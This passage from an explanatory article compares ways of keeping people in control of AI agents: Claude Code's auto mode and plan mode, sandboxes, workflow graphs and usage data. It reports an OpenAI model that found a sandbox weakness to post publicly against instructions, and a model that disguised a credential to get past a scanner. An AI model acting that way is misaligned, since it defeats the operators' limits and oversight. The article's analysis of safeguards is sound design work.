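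Counting refusals doesn't stop a single bad command that the check allows. The PocketOS deletion took one command and nine seconds. Limits on steps or spending can also miss a single bad command, although they catch an agent that repeats harmless actions without making progress.

### Other changes since March

Auto mode is now the default for new interactive sessions in the terminal and in the VS Code editor on every plan, unless someone has chosen otherwise. Three other changes or warnings in the documentation matter for approvals:

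- In March, the default rules blocked the agent from pushing code directly to a project's main branch. Now they allow it, though the content of the push still has to pass other checks. In a team where every change to the main branch goes live automatically, the agent could therefore release software without anyone's approval unless the team adds a rule of its own.
- If a user writes "don't push until I've looked", the classifier treats this as a reason to block. But it reads the sentence from the conversation each time. In a long session, Claude Code shortens the conversation to save space, and the sentence can disappear. For a firm guarantee, Anthropic recommends a deny rule, which the program stores separately.
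- An attempt to delete a critical folder, such as the user's home directory, brings up a request with a two-minute countdown in the terminal. If nobody answers, the program refuses the deletion. This is the safe default for an expired request, as with the refund, except that here the agent can carry on with other work.

### Approving a plan first

A person can also approve the whole approach before the agent starts. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent reads files, runs commands to explore, and writes a plan, but normally can't edit the project. The user can approve the plan, change it in a text editor, or ask the agent to revise it. After approving, the user either lets auto mode check the actions or reviews each edit.

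Plan approval fits how people seem to pay attention. It comes up once per task, and users reject plans far more often than single commands. It also catches mistakes that action checks aren't built for. For example, an agent might plan to rewrite a payment system when a two-line repair would do, which would waste a week even if every edit were safe.

But the agent writes the plan before it knows what it will find. In the example of the failing test, the plan might include "repair the test" but nothing about a database. Approving a plan also ends plan mode, after which the ordinary permission settings apply. A user who wants a say in large changes of direction can ask the agent for a new plan when the old one no longer fits, but this too is only an instruction that the model may fail to follow.

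Claude Code enforces the ban on editing during planning unless the user started an interactive terminal session with the option to bypass permission checks. In that case, it tells the model not to edit but doesn't prevent it from doing so.

### How people supervise agents in practice

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) is the largest source of data on how people use these safeguards. The company used full sessions from Claude Code and 998,481 random tool calls from its public API, which other companies use to build their own agents. Claude classified the data because privacy rules kept the researchers from reading it.

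People who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval about 20 per cent of the time. After 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic takes this as a sign that users move from approving each step to watching and stepping in. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* plays down the difference, saying that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

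We can't tell from the data which reading is right. New users who approve every step have less reason to interrupt, and experienced ones may take on harder tasks that need more correction. Users supplied missing technical information or corrected the agent in only about a third of the interruptions. In another 17 per cent, they interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Interrupting also works only if someone is watching and the action takes long enough for them to stop it, so it can't prevent a deletion that takes nine seconds.

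The agent itself stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. On the most complex tasks, it asked more than twice as often as on the simplest ones. These were the most common reasons for stopping:

| Why the agent stopped | Share |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To collect diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague request | 13% |
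| To ask for missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval before an action | 11% |

Most of these questions helped the agent do the right task, and only about one in nine was a request for permission. They can supplement a pause but not replace it, because an agent that is confidently wrong has no reason to ask. Anthropic cautions that the agent may be stopping at the wrong moments. Auto mode, released a month after the study, now encourages the agent to keep working without clarifying questions unless the user's request depends on them, so users may now get fewer questions than the study found.

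On the public API, 0.8 per cent of tool calls appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If someone could identify these calls beforehand, a person could approve every one of them by reviewing only about one call in 125.

The figure has limitations, though. Anthropic sampled tool calls, so agents that make hundreds of small edits count for much more than an agent that makes nine calls and then sends an email. The share for that last agent would be 10 per cent. Nearly half of all calls came from software development, where most changes are easy to undo. Some calls were probably tests with no real effects. Claude also classified each call after the fact with the surrounding text available, which is easier than writing a rule in advance.

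The study also found that 73 per cent of tool calls seemed to have a person involved in some way. Anthropic calls this an upper bound, because Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. The share was lower on complex tasks (67 per cent), where the agent had more freedom, than on simple ones (87 per cent).

### Letting the agent work and reviewing the result

If the agent can't reach anything valuable, nobody has to approve its steps. It can work in a sandbox on a copy of the program, where its mistakes don't affect the shared version, and a person reviews the finished change before it is merged. This replaces many small decisions with one at a known point, where the workflow can pause. A final review can also follow checks on the agent's actions. According to Anthropic, the robotics company Nuro runs research agents overnight in auto mode and has pull requests ready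 for review in the morning.

A sandbox takes work to maintain, because its settings have to change whenever the agent needs something new. Many tasks also need network access, and every permitted connection weakens the isolation. The finished work still has to be reviewed, and there may be more of it. Anthropic says that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25 per cent more pull requests. This comparison can't show that auto mode is the cause, because the customers chose to use it. Whatever the cause, someone has to read the additional code, and a reviewer who could judge one 40-line change may have ten to review.

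### A model that kept trying

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes what happened when the company let employees use a new model that could work on its own for very long periods. In a test, the model had to speed up the training of a small language model. It was told to post the results only on Slack, where OpenAI's staff could read them, but the test's public rules were to submit results to GitHub as a pull request.

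The model followed the public rules. The sandbox should have kept it from posting to the public site, but it spent about an hour looking for a weakness, found one and posted its method there in a pull request. Earlier models had given up when they couldn't get out. OpenAI quickly closed the pull request, but other participants had already seen it, and six successive record-setting entries cite it.

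Checking each action separately could in principle have stopped this. Publishing to GitHub when the user has said "only Slack" is a violation in a single action, and auto mode's current rules block pull requests to outside projects unless the user has named them. The case is better evidence that a sandbox may not contain a persistent model.

OpenAI's second example shows more clearly what checking actions one at a time misses. The model was trying to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner blocked its first attempt because it contained an access credential, so the model disguised the credential and tried again. Each step looked like ordinary programming on its own, and the aim was clear only from the sequence. The model told the user in its comments that it was getting around the scanner.

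Anthropic's classifier receives the agent's earlier tool calls and is instructed to judge the combined effect of a series of commands. But it doesn't receive the agent's comments, which in this case contained a confession. Anthropic accepts that loss of information to prevent an agent from persuading the classifier to approve an action.

OpenAI withdrew the model for a time and built a monitor that follows the whole run. If the monitor finds signs that the model is getting around a restriction, it pauses the session and alerts the user, who can end the run or let it continue. This is a conditional pause without a fixed location. The company also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and trained the new model to remember them better.

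When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor. One of these "minor" misses was a command to end every process the model had permission to end on a machine, which did no harm only because it timed out. The results are encouraging, but the set was small and OpenAI gives no numbers, so there is no miss rate to use in the cost rule.

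### A refund with a new payee

In the refund shop example, the two designs differ when something unexpected happens. A customer writes that her 80-dollar shoes arrived damaged and adds, "Please send the money to my sister's account, and use that one from now on."

The original workflow graph has no place for the second request. Node 1 extracts the order number and the reason, and the rest of the message is lost. The employee approves 80 dollars, which correctly goes back to the customer's card, but the shop ignores her other request. The graph needs a default route for such messages. Node 1 would also record whether a message contains anything the form has no field for, and a conditional edge would send those messages to a person. The model at node 1 could still overlook a request, but the overlooked request would then have no effect.

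A flexible agent can handle the whole message. It might ask for proof of identity, add the sister's account, pay the refund and write a friendly reply. It might also take "from now on" to mean that two earlier refunds still being processed should go to the new account, which nobody at the shop would have thought to forbid.

An action check like auto mode's would be little help here. It tests whether the user requested the action, which makes sense when a developer is working on his own project. In the shop, the customer writes the messages, and a fraudster who has taken over the customer's email account will explicitly request the new payee. The check should instead test whether the shop permits the action for this customer, and plain code with access to the shop's records can often do that better than a language model.

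The differences go beyond this one case:

| | Fixed workflow graph | Flexible agent |
|---|---|---|
| Unforeseen cases | Need a default route to a person | Can find its own solution, which may include an action nobody listed |
| Predictability | All routes are on the drawing | Two runs of the same request can take different actions |
| Audit | Someone can check the routes before any run | Someone has to read the log after each run |
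| Reviewer load | One request for each case that reaches a pause | Few requests, but often about unfamiliar situations |
| Delay | Until a person answers | Usually seconds for a check, but hours if the agent gets stuck overnight |
| Upkeep | Redraw the graph when the process changes | Maintain rules and sandboxes, and test again when the model changes |

Upkeep may be the most underestimated of these. An action check needs continuing work, even though a graph looks like more because somebody has to draw it. Anthropic's check started with "more than twenty" rules about what to block, and the documentation now lists about 45, some of them very specific. Anthropic does that work for its users, but a company that builds its own agent has to do it itself.

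For refunds, the graph is still the better choice because many claims are similar and the unusual ones can go to an employee. It loses this advantage when most cases are unusual, because a graph that sends 80 per cent of its cases down the default route has automated very little.

### An old argument and a few measurements

In 2025, OpenAI and LangChain argued publicly about the two designs, in what Latent Space's *In the Matter of OpenAI vs LangGraph* called a silent war that had become loud. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* recommended agents for work such as processing a home insurance claim, where software has to interpret documents and talk to people. For tasks that didn't meet its criteria, it said that "a deterministic solution may suffice". LangChain's *How to think about agent frameworks* replied that the guide contained "some misguided takes", and argued that real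 systems combine workflows and agents, which need much the same supporting features.

Both companies had products to promote, and neither supported its argument with a measured comparison. The products have since become more similar. LangChain now offers a ready-made agent loop where developers can insert their own checks, and treats LangGraph as the layer that runs agents in production. The agent approval component described earlier is one of those checks.

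Later measurements cover only part of the question. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Claude Opus 5 solved about the same number of the 45 tasks in every version of Claude Code, including one without a shell and one that was a year old. The result without a shell is the most interesting for safety because it suggests that a team can sometimes remove the most dangerous tool and still have the agent solve about as many tasks. But with only 45 tasks, the success rate is uncertain by about 12 percentage points in either direction, so the experiment could easily miss a moderate drop. It also tested only flexible agents. A direct comparison with a fixed graph would require running the same few thousand refund claims through both designs, including some unusual and fraudulent ones, and counting wrong payments, unresolved claims and minutes of employees' time.

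### A flexible agent inside a fixed graph

A shop doesn't have to choose one design for the whole process. It can let an agent do the open-ended part and keep the irreversible part in a graph. For the customer with the new payee, the combined workflow would go like this:

1. *The agent investigates.* Inside a single node, it reads the message, looks up orders and asks the customer questions. It can read records and draft text, but it has no tool that pays money or changes an account. An action check covers its other tools, and a stop rule limits its steps and spending.
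2. *The agent fills in a proposal.* The form has fixed fields for the order, amount and payee, and one for anything else the customer wants.
3. *Plain code checks the proposal.* It compares the amount with the price paid and the payee with the original card. A new payee goes to the fraud specialist, and anything in the last field goes to an employee.
4. *The run pauses.* The reviewer sees the customer's message, the order and the exact payment.
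5. *A separate service pays.* Only this service holds the credential, and it pays only what the reviewer approved.

The pause should be in its own node. If it were inside the agent's node, LangGraph would rerun that node from its first line after the person answered, and the agent might propose something different. The agent's node also needs an edge that sends runs ended by the stop rule to a person who can see how far the agent got.

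Coding agents can use a similar arrangement, in which the agent works in a sandbox on its own branch and a person approves the merge or the release. In Claude Code, a developer can add an "ask" rule for commands that push code. Claude Code applies these rules before the classifier, so the request appears even in auto mode. But the rule matches the command's text, and the agent may be able to do the same thing with a different command. Setting the requirement on the server that holds the shared code is safer, because it applies however the agent sends its change.

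This design reduces the number of requests. If only one of an agent's 125 tool calls is irreversible, the reviewer gets one request instead of 125 and can spend several minutes on it.

The arrangement depends on keeping irreversible actions out of the agent's node, which is difficult because even a web search can disclose a customer's private details, and a later pause cannot undo the disclosure. The action check and the sandbox have to cover such cases, with the error rates described above. The reviewer also sees only the end of the agent's work. If the agent overlooked an earlier refund for the same shoes, its proposal may still look complete, so the plain code in step 3 should look up earlier refunds itself rather than rely on the agent's account.
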